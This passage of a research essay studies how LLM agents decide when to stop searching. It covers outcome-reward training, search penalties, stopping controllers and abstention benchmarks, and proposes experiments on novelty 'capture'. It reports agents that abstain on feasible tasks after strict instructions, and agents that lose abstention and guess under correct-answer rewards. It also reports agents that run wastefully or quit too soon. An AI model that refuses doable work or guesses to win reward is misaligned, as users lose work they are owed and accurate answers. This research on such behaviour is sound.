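The students who scrolled freely finished in an average of 3.33 minutes, or under seven seconds per post, compared with 8.67 minutes for those who had to react. They also remembered much less. Their scores on a surprise memory test were equivalent to correctly judging whether they had seen a post about 73% of the time, compared with 93% for the other group. The pauses may have helped simply by making people look at each post for longer.

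Everyone had to get through all 30 posts, so the experiment can't show whether the pauses would have made anyone stop sooner. Of the students who had to react, 53% found it frustrating and only 20% wanted more apps to work that way. Ruiz and colleagues describe an earlier, less intrusive attempt, which notified Twitter users when they had run out of new posts. Those users felt more in control of their scrolling.

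An agent doesn't have autoplay in this sense, because continuing takes as much of a decision as answering does.

### Interest, tuning and time

People's feelings can draw them into a feed or get them out of it. *The Predictive Utility of Reward-Based Motives* reports that people often use social networks to pass the time, for example when they are bored in a queue. Curiosity wears off as people learn what they wanted to know, according to *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information*.

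None of the experiments described so far shows that language-model agents have anything that works like interest or boredom. An agent without them would have one less reason to stay on a novel source and one less reason to leave a dull one. A person would surely have tired of Funnel's database query long before running it for the 254th time. This makes people a poor guide to agents, since we'd expect people to be more easily captured by novelty and less prone to repetition loops.

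The feeds that hold people's attention are also far from random. *Addictive Features of Social Media/Messenger Platforms and Freemium Games* lists showing users what they like as one way to prolong use, and companies can learn what users like from what they watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment in which better recommendations increased viewing time by 0.37% and the number of different titles watched by 1.2%. The effect is small, but the system was presumably already good. The paper cites an estimate that returning to the main recommendation method of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch by 4%.

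Tuning can even reduce novelty. *WatchLens* (2026) compared recommendations similar to the current video with more varied ones. The median total viewing time for the 30 participants was 1,078.5 seconds with similar videos and 700.2 seconds with varied ones, which suggests that variety was not what kept them watching. Participants had presumably chosen videos they liked, so similar ones suited them.

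The program behind the cinema site doesn't adjust its pages to its visitors. Someone could build a site that recorded which pages kept agents longest and generated more like them. Such a site might well hold agents better than random local history does, but novelty might not be the reason.

People also feel time passing, and agents presumably don't, but this may protect people less than it seems. In the picture maze, some of the 4-franc group explored the random region even though the extra clicks took time and couldn't earn them anything more. The researchers didn't test whether these participants would have stopped if the time had mattered more to them. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* reports that expecting more effort doesn't make people less curious, though a curious person might still decide not to bother. An agent faces only the penalties that its training, prompt or harness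 imposes, and in the experiment with the broken search tool, telling the smaller models the price of each search did little to make them stop sooner.

Agents might still have learned to seek novelty from human writing. But people seldom write down what they scrolled past, so text may contain little evidence of the habit. In the picture maze, the 57 people were drawn to the pictures they had seen least. By contrast, when researchers looked at a language model's choices, Gemma2 27B usually went back to a button it had already tried, even when its own calculation favored a new one.

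## Training agents to stop, and limits set from outside

An outcome reward, which depends only on whether the answer is correct, trains agents to search but gives them little reason to stop. Researchers have tried penalizing searches during training and using separate programs to end runs. Most of these remedies help an agent that already has its answer. Few would help an agent on the cinema site, which has no answer to find, and some could keep it there longer.

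### What a reward for correct answers teaches

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each training question several times. The training program compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question. It then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in above-average attempts and less likely to repeat those in below-average ones.

Suppose an agent attempts the same question five times. Two runs answer correctly and two answer wrongly, all after three searches. The fifth finds nothing useful in its first eight searches, finds the answer on its ninth, and answers correctly. Each correct run earns a reward of 1 and each wrong run earns 0, so the average is 0.6. Each run's score is its reward minus that average, which is +0.4 for a correct run and −0.6 for a wrong one.

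The run with nine searches gets the same score as the correct runs with three, so training reinforces everything it did, including the eight searches that found nothing. Answering after three searches has scored +0.4 twice and −0.6 twice, for a total of −0.4, while searching a fourth time has scored +0.4. The agent will now be more likely to keep searching on similar questions.

That's the right lesson if searches carry no penalty, as under this reward. But suppose the agent improves until all five runs are correct, some after three searches and some after nine. Every run now scores zero, so training does nothing to remove the six extra searches.

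The agent learns even less from questions that have no answer. Five runs on the cinema question would all earn 0, unless one happened to guess the number of seats. A run that gave up after two pages would earn the same as one that clicked until the budget ran out. Abstaining also earns 0, so where a guess is sometimes right, training favors guessing over abstaining.

*EchoSpec* (2026) measured this loss of abstention in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted. The model abstained on 47% of these questions before training and on 3–14% after at most 100 steps of training that rewarded exactly correct answers.

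Outcome rewards can also produce agents that stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a test called SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. In *EchoSpec*, searches ended early when many documents echoed the same claim. The share of runs that reached the primary evidence fell from 53–72% with one such document to 20–31% with eight. An agent trained with an outcome reward learns to stop at whatever point worked on its training questions. If nearly all of those questions have answers, the agent has little chance to learn to recognize a hopeless search.

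### Charging for each search

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked how an agent's searching changed during training with an outcome reward. By step 50, nearly every run included a search, even on questions the model could answer from memory. The share of searches made after the agent had enough evidence kept rising until it reached about half.

The obvious remedy is to put a price on searching. Suppose stopping earlier saves five searches but lowers the chance of a correct answer from 0.80 to 0.76. With a price of p per search, stopping early is better if

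5p > 0.80 − 0.76, or p > 0.008

The price of 0.05 in the earlier worked example is more than six times this break-even price. At 0.05, the agent should give up four correct answers in every hundred questions to save 500 searches. Whether this is a good trade depends on what a correct answer is worth. If it is worth $10, the break-even price is eight cents per search.

When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty, the agent searched much less, but its accuracy fell below that of an agent trained without one. Training collapsed around step 250. They blame the penalty for suppressing searches the agent needed. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also warns that strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools altogether.

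GRPO may have made this worse because it usually divides scores by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question, which magnifies small differences. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a question it can't yet answer, with a penalty of 0.01 per search. In three attempts it searches twice and gets a reward of −0.02, and in the fourth it doesn't search and gets 0. After rescaling, the attempt without a search scores +1.73, exactly what one correct attempt among four would score if searches carried no penalty. So even a tiny penalty can strongly discourage searching on hard questions. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* reports that training with GRPO became unstable, and suggests that small differences in tool penalties may have had a similar effect.

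A fixed penalty also does not adjust for what the agent has learned. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a search that was necessary early in training could be unnecessary later.

### A penalty that depends on the question

Tang and colleagues' method, SAAS, keeps checking which questions require a search. The agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without. The results determine the penalty for searching, which applies only to runs with a fully correct answer. In the table, α is the penalty per search.

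| Results for this question | Penalty for a correct run |
|---|---|
| At least two runs correct without search | α for every search |
| None correct without search, some correct with it | α for every search beyond the fewest in any correct run |
| Anything else | None |

Suppose the agent never answers a question correctly without searching, and its correct runs use two, three and nine searches. Their rewards are reduced by 0, α and 7α, so the nine-search run no longer scores as well as the others. Wrong answers receive no search penalty, so the agent can't improve its reward by failing with fewer searches. The penalties start only after accuracy has stopped improving under a plain outcome reward.

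The next table gives averages over seven question sets for models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. HiPRAG is a rival method that penalizes individual searches it identifies as unnecessary.

| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B searches per question | 7B accuracy | 7B searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 41.2% | 1.47 | 42.9% | 1.25 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

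With the larger model, SAAS was slightly less accurate than HiPRAG but made fewer than half as many searches. Redundant searches made up 6.3% of its total, compared with 18.9% for Search-R1. SAAS still searched on 45.9% of the questions it could have answered from memory. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, it answered 47.8% correctly, compared with 56.0% for HiPRAG.

Applying the penalties from the start, instead of introducing them later, lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9% and saved only another 0.18 searches per question.

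But SAAS doesn't train an agent to give up. If no run answers a question, the last row of the penalty table applies, and the agent can search for as long as its budget allows without penalty. Training with SAAS should make an agent stop sooner once it has found the seat count, but it gives the agent no reason to leave a site that doesn't have it.

### Rewarding thrift, recovery and abstention

An earlier method, OTC (2025), gives a larger reward to correct answers that take fewer tool calls. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), OTC's target is the fewest calls in any correct run on the same question, so the target moves as the agent changes. If a question needs two searches but every correct run used at least five, the target is five, and three wasted searches are not penalized. SAAS has the same weakness. A lucky guess after one search would cause the opposite problem by making careful runs look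 wasteful.

Reports of OTC's effect on accuracy conflict. *ToolSciVer* (2026) describes a model that checks scientific claims using visual tools. Adding OTC's efficiency term raised its accuracy by 4.24 and 5.14 percentage points on two tests and cut tool calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per example. The test prompt encouraged tool use, so there may have been more unnecessary calls than usual to remove. *AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that OTC lowers accuracy, by 14.2% in one case. That comparison used a very small model and allowed OTC up to three calls but the competing method only one, so it isn't a reliable test of either method.

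Deciding what to do when a tool fails is a different skill from saving calls. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on customer-service tasks with three kinds of tool failure. In some tasks, the tool would eventually work if the agent tried again. In others, the agent had to switch to another tool. In the rest, nothing would work, and the agent was supposed to stop and escalate the problem. A completed task earned a reward of up to 1, minus 0.02 for each step after the twelfth. Making the same call four times reduced the reward to zero.

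When tools failed, the original model completed 20.1% of new tasks and the trained model completed 26.4%. Giving the original model notes on how often each tool recovered and what could replace it helped more than training, raising its completion rate to 36.9%. With both training and notes, the model completed 40.8%.

These results cover only retrying and switching. Training included impossible tasks, but the agent earned no reward for recognizing them. The existing benchmarks had no way to score correct stopping, and the researchers didn't want to add a reward that might encourage agents to quit too soon. Their penalty for repetition would not affect an agent on the cinema site, since each click there opens a different page.

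*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the missing case by training search agents that can validly end a run with "not enough information". Suppose abstaining gave a reward of 0.2. Runs that abstained on the cinema question would then score better than runs that guessed wrongly or used up the budget, and the agent could learn from that difference. But the reward would be the same whether the agent abstained after two pages or ninety, so it would also need a penalty for each search to learn to stop early.

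Combining the two rewards creates a new risk that an agent will abstain when more searching would improve its chance of answering correctly. For example, five more searches might raise that chance from 0.1 to 0.4 on a hard question, where a correct answer earns 1 and abstaining earns 0.2. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, searching and then answering has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, so the agent should abstain immediately. With a penalty of 0.008, the expected reward is 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.36, so it should keep searching.

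### Controllers that reward novelty

A separate program can tell an agent to stop, whatever the agent has learned, as the harness did in the experiment with the broken search tool. Some of these programs rely on measurements that give higher scores to new pages, even when the pages are worthless.

The controller in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* works only during training, and its interventions become rarer until the agent has to manage without it. It calculates the usefulness of each search as

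usefulness = 0.5 × novelty + 0.5 × effectiveness

Novelty measures how different the retrieved text is from earlier text. Effectiveness, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how much the text raises the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The controller tells the agent to stop when usefulness has been below 0.2 for two searches in a row.

An unhelpful page still gets a usefulness score equal to half its novelty. If its novelty is above 0.4, the controller never signals the agent to stop. If two such pages in a row have novelty of 0.6 or more, their usefulness reaches the 0.3 threshold for continuing, and the controller can signal the agent to search once more when it tries to answer. Pages of invented local history might resemble each other too much to score that high, but highly varied filler could teach an agent to keep searching when it should stop.

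Multiplying novelty by effectiveness would solve this problem, because a useless page would always score zero. When the researchers tried it, average accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 41.1% when they added the two. But they trained and tested their agents on Wikipedia, where the agents were unlikely to meet an endless supply of new but worthless pages.

Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026), in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, built a controller that monitors research agents. After each search, a language model receives measurements including the share of retrieved documents that are new and the similarity of the latest query to the previous one. The model can then let the agent continue, suggest a different search or end the run. Across seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus, the controller reduced the number of searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by three percentage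 points.

It also made agents search more when they had been stopping too soon. One agent, AgentCPM-Report, went from 14.4 searches to 18.2, and the share of relevant documents it found rose from 18.6% to 30.5%.

The controller's instructions call near-zero novelty over many searches "the essential condition for stopping". As long as plenty of new documents arrive, the controller should let the agent continue, even if the agent has already covered every part of the question. This works in a fixed collection, where stuck agents tend to retrieve the same documents again. On the cinema site, every page would be new, and the controller would treat this as progress. The controller can step in when an agent's queries stray far from the user's question, but it would have no such reason to step in here because queries about the cinema would stay on topic.

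One of Soudani and colleagues' failed cases shows that the controller can prolong a hopeless search even without endless novelty. The agent had correctly identified the actor Edward Norton but was trying to confirm which university a director had attended, which no document in the collection stated. The controller kept suggesting new approaches for about 30 steps before ending the search. The run took 63 steps, compared with 32 without the controller.

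### Evidence checks, detectors and caps

Some controllers check whether the agent has enough evidence. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) describes one that stops a search only when the retrieved text supports every claim the answer needs. The controller reduced redundant searching on three sets of questions with little loss of accuracy.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a stricter check. The agent may declare a task complete only if each claim in its answer comes with evidence from the run and a program can reconstruct the claimed value from that evidence. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, this check let through none of 288 unsafe completions, while a simpler check let through 252.

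Liu's check prevents an agent from finishing too early, which is almost the opposite of getting it to give up. The cinema site would never provide sufficient evidence, so an agent that had to pass the check before leaving would never leave. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) avoids this problem by letting the agent finish either when it has enough evidence or when it recognizes that more searching is unlikely to help. The second condition depends on the model's own judgment, and many agents have trouble judging this.

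Simpler controls count events such as retries. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) mentions a plugin for Google's agent software that retries a failed tool up to three times. A limit like this wouldn't have stopped Funnel's agent, because the query it kept repeating never failed.

*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes two counters for long scientific projects. One ends the run after six identical turns that change nothing. The other counts turns that leave the project's files and shared notes unchanged, whatever the agent writes. The second counter could detect an agent reading one fresh page after another, but it only issues a warning every fifteen turns. An agent that saved notes on each new shopkeeper would keep resetting it.

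| Control | Would it end a run on fresh but useless pages? |
|---|---|
| Duplicate detector | No, because every page and link is different |
| Limit on retries after errors | No, because every page loads correctly |
| Controller that stops when novelty runs out | No |
| Check for sufficient evidence | No, unless the agent can also give up |
| Counter for lack of lasting progress | Only if it can end the run and the agent's notes don't count as progress |
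| Limit on consecutive useless results | Yes, if the agent or another program recognizes them as useless |
| Cap on steps or spending | Yes |

The cap is the only control in the table that doesn't depend on recognizing anything about the source. It also ends long productive runs, and nothing discourages an agent from wasting the budget before it reaches the cap.

A controller can redirect an agent instead of ending the run. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) describes a sensor that detects when a search is making little progress and makes the agent change strategy. In three example runs, the agents then started finding useful information again. Such a change might get an agent off the cinema site, but the agent would still have to decide when to stop trying other sites.

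### What developers ask for

Claude's constitution, Anthropic's January 2026 statement of how it wants its models to behave, allows Claude to bring unnecessary work to an orderly close, or at least seek human attention before continuing. This applies if Claude notices more and more activity around a question that is settled in substance, or notices that no human knows a process is still running.

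This would cover an agent that keeps confirming an answer it already has. It less clearly covers the cinema question, which remains open however many pages the agent reads. An agent could reasonably treat the matter as settled once it concluded that the answer wasn't online, but that conclusion is hard to reach. The guidance is also more a permission to stop than a rule about when to stop, though permission may be enough for some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5.

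Other developers worry more about agents giving up. For this reason, the Amazon team behind the customer-service experiment did not reward abstaining. Soudani and colleagues tell their controller to stop the agent only for "thoroughly demonstrated exhaustion", after several attempts to redirect it have failed. *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026) goes further and trains a model to keep searching an image after failed attempts. The trained model was much better at changing its approach and recovering from a failed search.

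### Leaving just before a source pays off

Developers have good reason to worry about agents that give up early. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* compares the damage from stopping one search too early and one too late. After the agent had learned when to stop, the researchers either removed its last search or made it search once more.

| Questions | Usual accuracy | Without the last search | With one extra search |
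|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 40.1% | 51.8% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 29.4% | 38.1% |

Stopping one search too early lowered accuracy by 11 to 13 percentage points, while searching once too often lowered it by about two. These figures alone would give a developer good reason to choose an agent that errs toward searching, but they come from questions with known answers. If an agent trained on such questions learns that continued searching always turns up something useful, it will spend too long on a source that has nothing useful.

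Soudani and colleagues' controller also has mixed effects when it ends a run. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions where it did this, agents found more relevant documents than they did without it in 35% of cases and fewer in 18%. In one run, the agent had found the film the user was asking about, *Lipstick*, and was making a final check. The controller stopped the search because it was returning only familiar documents. The agent then gave an answer that didn't name the film, although it had answered correctly after 37 steps when run without the controller.

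In another case, an agent without the controller spent 89 steps looking for an actress prosecuted over a play and never found her. With the controller, its searches also failed at first, and a suggestion to try Turkey didn't help. The controller then suggested Greece under the military junta, and the next search found five of the seven relevant documents. A rule that ended the run after five unhelpful searches would probably have stopped the agent before it found the answer.

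How long an agent should wait for a slow source depends on how common such sources are. Suppose an agent has seen five useless results from a source. Some sources like this produce a useful result on the tenth try, and the rest never do. As in the earlier example, a useful result raises the chance of a correct answer by 0.5. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the penalty for five more searches is 0.25, so the agent should continue only if more than half of such sources are slow rather than worthless. With a penalty of 0.008 per search, the total is 0.04, and the agent should continue if more than 8% are slow.

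A developer can set the penalty for searching but usually has to guess the share of slow sources, which may be very different on the open web than in training. A wrong guess would do less damage if the agent asked the user before giving up. The person asking about the cinema might know that the records are in an unscanned ledger, or might think another twenty searches are worth paying for.

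## Testing whether an agent stops for the right reason

An agent that stops at a deadline or after a fixed number of steps can score as well as one that responds to its source, so Zhang and colleagues also doubled the budget and compared runs at the same step. Several benchmarks now test whether agents give up on hopeless tasks, but nobody seems to have run the comparison that would detect capture.

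### Benchmarks for giving up

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the data, and because of that change the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. For example, the user might mention a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 3 pm, or a tool the task depends on might always return an error.

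An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability p passes p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 17 models, passing 59.5% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%, but the two made different mistakes. Gemini handled 90.5% of the feasible tasks and 65.4% of the infeasible ones correctly, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%.

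To separate poor judgment from a bias towards acting, the researchers used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of hopeless tasks on which the agent abstains, F is the share of feasible tasks on which it abstains, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. An agent with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2 and a c of 0. An agent with H = 50% and F = 2.3% has about the same d′ but a c of 1. The second agent tells hopeless tasks from feasible ones as well as the first does, but it needs stronger evidence before it abstains.

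This distinction affects what a developer should do. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check each request and refuse if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash, which had a strong bias towards acting, rose from 40.1% to 62.9% of pairs. Opus 4.7, which had almost no bias, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it abstained on 41% of the feasible tasks, up from 19%.

The benchmark is less informative about how long agents take to give up. When the reason to stop emerged during the run, agents that stopped correctly made an average of 0.5 to 2.7 further calls, depending on the model. But these tasks contain a definite sign of trouble, such as an error message, which the cinema site never provides. The main scores also leave out runs that reached the turn limit, which are the most obvious cases of failing to stop. Counting all such runs as failures made little difference, however, with the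 best score then 58.2%.

*Agentic Abstention* (2026), by Luo, Wen and Wang, focuses more on timing. According to Liu and colleagues, the researchers adapted an online-shopping benchmark, a command-line benchmark and a set of unanswerable questions so that some tasks were impossible, for instance because the shop didn't stock the item. They measured whether agents stopped and how quickly. Zhang and colleagues point out that this benchmark has a fixed search budget, which can itself act as a deadline.

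In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that three strong models had all used to complete them. Nine models then wrongly continued on 23.5% to 73.9% of these tasks. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

The original, feasible tasks were scored separately. GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120b had the lowest success rates on them, 51.1% and 50.1%, although they were the best at stopping on impossible tasks. The success rates alone don't show whether these models found the feasible tasks harder or gave up on some they could have done.

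The paper also lists how many of the impossible tasks each model completed correctly, and these counts exactly match its counts of wrong continuations. One of the two labels must be wrong, since a model that completed a task correctly had good reason to continue. The models certainly gave some correct answers. In 91 of 100 that the researchers checked, the model had called none of the required tools and had possibly answered from memory. A test for capture should therefore use questions about invented facts, which no model could have memorized.

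### An experiment with four kinds of site

The following experiment is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented. An agent has to collect as many facts as it can about an imaginary town from a single website. Each fact adds 1 point, and each page opened subtracts 0.1. The agent may open up to forty pages and can stop at any time by submitting its list.

Half the sites are useful, and each of their pages has a one-in-four chance of supplying a new fact from the list. The other half never supply one. The agent knows these odds but not which kind of site it has.

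Within each half, some sites have new paragraphs on every page. The others repeat the same few paragraphs, slightly reworded, and put any useful fact on an added line. The agent therefore can't tell from repetition whether a site is useful. The main measure is how many pages the agent opens before it leaves.

On a useful site, each page is worth an average of 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, so the agent should use the whole budget. After k useless pages and no useful ones, the chance that the site is useful is 0.75^k / (0.75^k + 1). Because a single success would make all the remaining pages worth opening, the agent should leave only after nine useless pages, when the chance has fallen to 7%.

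The table shows the average number of pages that four imaginary agents would open.

| Agent | Useful, fresh | Useful, repetitive | Useless, fresh | Useless, repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps going out of inertia | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Stops on the evidence | 38 | 38 | 9 | 9 |
| Is attracted to novelty | 40 | 38 | 16 | 9 |
| Misreads repetition | 39 | 29 | 11 | 4 |

The inertial agent ignores what it finds. The evidence-based agent averages 38 on useful sites because it occasionally gets nine useless pages in a row and leaves. The third agent reasons the same way but adds 0.08 to the value of each fresh page, so it stays on the useless fresh site for seven more pages.

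The last agent isn't attracted to novelty. It assumes that 10% of the pages on a broken site repeat earlier ones, compared with 5% on a working site, so it treats each repeat as evidence that the site is broken. It also stays seven pages longer on the fresh useless site than on the repetitive one. Both agents are captured by the definition used so far, but a researcher who looked only at the two useless sites couldn't tell which agent was attracted to novelty.

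### Matching what the agent believes

This confound is serious because Qwen3-8B was much more likely to call an unhelpful paragraph useful when it first appeared than when it appeared again. The useful sites provide one check, because the agent that misreads repetition often leaves a useful but repetitive site too early, after 29 pages on average, while the agent attracted to novelty stays for 38.

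Researchers can also try to correct the mistaken belief by telling the agent that useful and useless sites are equally likely to repeat themselves. A short explanation can have a large effect. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), GPT-5.4-Mini reached 84% accuracy when researchers responded to a failure by telling it what was wrong with its tools, but only 52% when they gave it ten more rounds instead.

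Researchers could test whether the correction has worked by questioning a copy of the agent after each page, as Zhang and colleagues did. The copy would rate how useful the last page was and estimate the chance that later pages will supply a fact. A choice between "useful" and "useless" would be too coarse, because an agent can call every page useless and still estimate a higher chance for one site than for the other.

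If the estimates still differ, researchers can compare the agent's decisions at points where its estimates for the two sites are equal. The agent that misreads repetition leaves either site once it thinks the site has less than roughly a 7% chance of being useful. The agent attracted to novelty leaves the repetitive site at 7% but stays on the fresh one until the chance is about 1%. However, the small models in the search experiment often acted against their own estimates, so equal estimates don't guarantee that an agent is acting on the same beliefs at both sites. The check with the useful sites doesn't depend on self-reports.

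The two kinds of page should also have the same length and layout, and the harness should keep the full history of both. It should randomize the order of any options, because moving a tool to the top of a menu can change how often an agent uses it.

### Choosing between two useless sites

If an agent uses all forty pages on every site, the first experiment can't show whether it would stay longer on a fresh one. The open models in the search experiment would probably behave this way. But some of them readily switched to a second tool when they had one, so it may help to let the agent choose between sites.

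In this version, the agent must open twenty pages, divided as it likes between two equally useless sites, one varied and one repetitive. It visits both sites first, and researchers tell it in the prompt that neither will supply anything on the list. Without that information, a sensible agent would prefer the varied site, because a new page could still contain something useful. If researchers randomize the sites' names and order, an agent indifferent to novelty should show no consistent preference.

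*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) provides a template for such a test. A model toured four rooms, each with letters on a different theme, then chose freely which to visit. In later conditions, the researchers charged the model coins for entry or rewarded it with coins, in amounts that varied by room.

Deductions would also measure how strongly variety attracts the agent. If the agent divides its visits equally when a varied page deducts 0.13 and a repetitive one deducts 0.10, it values variety at 0.03 per page. In the first experiment, a bonus of that size would keep it on the useless fresh site for eleven pages instead of nine.

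Random local history may be too dull to attract a language model, so another version of the experiment should use true, interesting facts unrelated to the town. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 1998 study by Harp and Mayer, who found that adding interesting but irrelevant details to a lesson made people remember less of its main ideas.

These facts must be equally irrelevant in every condition, because relevance itself strongly affects whether an agent gets distracted. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents on command-line tasks with planted distractions. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of the distractions unrelated to the task but only 50% of those closely related to it. A fair test might compare surprising facts about deep-sea fish with routine measurements of the same fish. The facts should also postdate the model's training, or they may not be new to it.

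If an agent stays longer with the surprising facts even when they repeat, it may be interested in the subject rather than in novelty. A preference for new facts over equally interesting repeated ones would be better evidence of capture.

### Penalizing both mistakes

Which agent looks best depends on the mixture of sites. The following table shows the average scores of three simple agents in the first experiment, again with invented numbers. The second agent leaves if its first nine pages are useless and otherwise uses the whole budget.

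| Agent | Useless sites | Useful sites | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves immediately | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves after nine useless pages | −0.9 | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| Never leaves | −4.0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that never looks at anything would get the top score on a test with only useless sites, and training on that test would teach agents to quit. A test with only useful sites would instead favor an agent that never gives up.

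Checks on whether a task is complete have the same problem. Liu notes that a rule that always returns "continue" never approves an unsafe completion, but is useless. One language model that reviewed the whole log blocked most unsafe completions, but it also kept 18 of 36 properly finished runs from ending.

Quitting early can also look efficient. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents had to find the best product in an online shop. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks. Each time, it stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable but inferior product.

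The set should therefore include sites that supply nothing for the first ten or fifteen pages and then become useful. Otherwise an agent could do well by learning a single cut-off. The harness rule in the search experiment used one, and it did well until sources recovered later than its designers had allowed for. Researchers should fix in advance when each site becomes useful. Chen and colleagues point out that when tools fail at random, an agent that retries blindly can look robust because the fault happened to clear.

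Researchers should then judge each decision to leave by the odds the agent was told, not by what the site would have supplied later.

It also helps to find out which early stops do any harm. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, replayed about 6,000 recorded runs of coding agents and tested the code as it stood after each command. They calculate the change in the success rate from a rule that stops runs early as

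change = −r · u · δ

where r is the share of runs the rule stops, u is the share of those in which the agent would have changed its code afterwards, and δ is the net share of those changes that would have repaired it. If a rule stops 80% of runs, the agent would have changed its code in a quarter of them, and the changes would have repaired 10% more cases than they broke, success falls by 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.1, or two percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more than they repaired, so stopping early improved the results.

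*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) identifies late stops in a similar way. It counts a search as avoidable if a fixed model could already have answered correctly from the documents retrieved so far. This criterion doesn't work for a useless site, because the answer never becomes available however much the agent reads. A test for capture therefore has to rely on the stated odds.

What counts as stopping also depends on the purpose of the test. Xie and colleagues did not count an agent as abstaining if it expressed doubt but kept searching, and *AgentAbstain* also failed agents that stopped without explaining why. Users need that explanation, but it isn't necessary for showing that an agent has left a useless site.

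### If novelty makes no difference

A null result would be informative only if the experiment could have detected capture. Suppose the difference between the two useless sites varies across towns with a standard deviation of six pages. Fewer than ten towns would then give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of seven pages, but it would take about seventy towns to have the same chance of detecting an average difference of two pages.

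Yang and colleagues could compare stopping rules with 56 tasks instead of about 1,200 by applying the rules to the same recorded runs. Reusing recorded runs wouldn't work for comparing fresh and repetitive pages, since an agent that reads different pages may act differently afterward. The experiment would need new runs on both versions of each town.

Researchers should also decide beforehand the largest difference they would treat as unimportant. Yang and colleagues found that one stopping rule cut costs by 23% and lowered success by one percentage point. But they could not rule out a loss of more than two points, the limit they had set, so they did not conclude that the rule was harmless. Likewise, an observed difference of one page between the sites would not rule out capture if the true difference could plausibly be six.

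If an agent responded to usefulness, left both useless sites after about nine pages and showed no preference in the choice test, that would be good evidence that this kind of novelty doesn't keep it reading. It would not show that the agent generally stops at the right time. An agent that left every useless site after thirty pages would also show no effect of novelty, but it would read twenty-one pages too many each time.

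The result also would not apply to a site that adapts its pages to its visitors, or to a harness that drops old pages so that repeated ones look new. A model later trained with an exploration bonus would need its own test.
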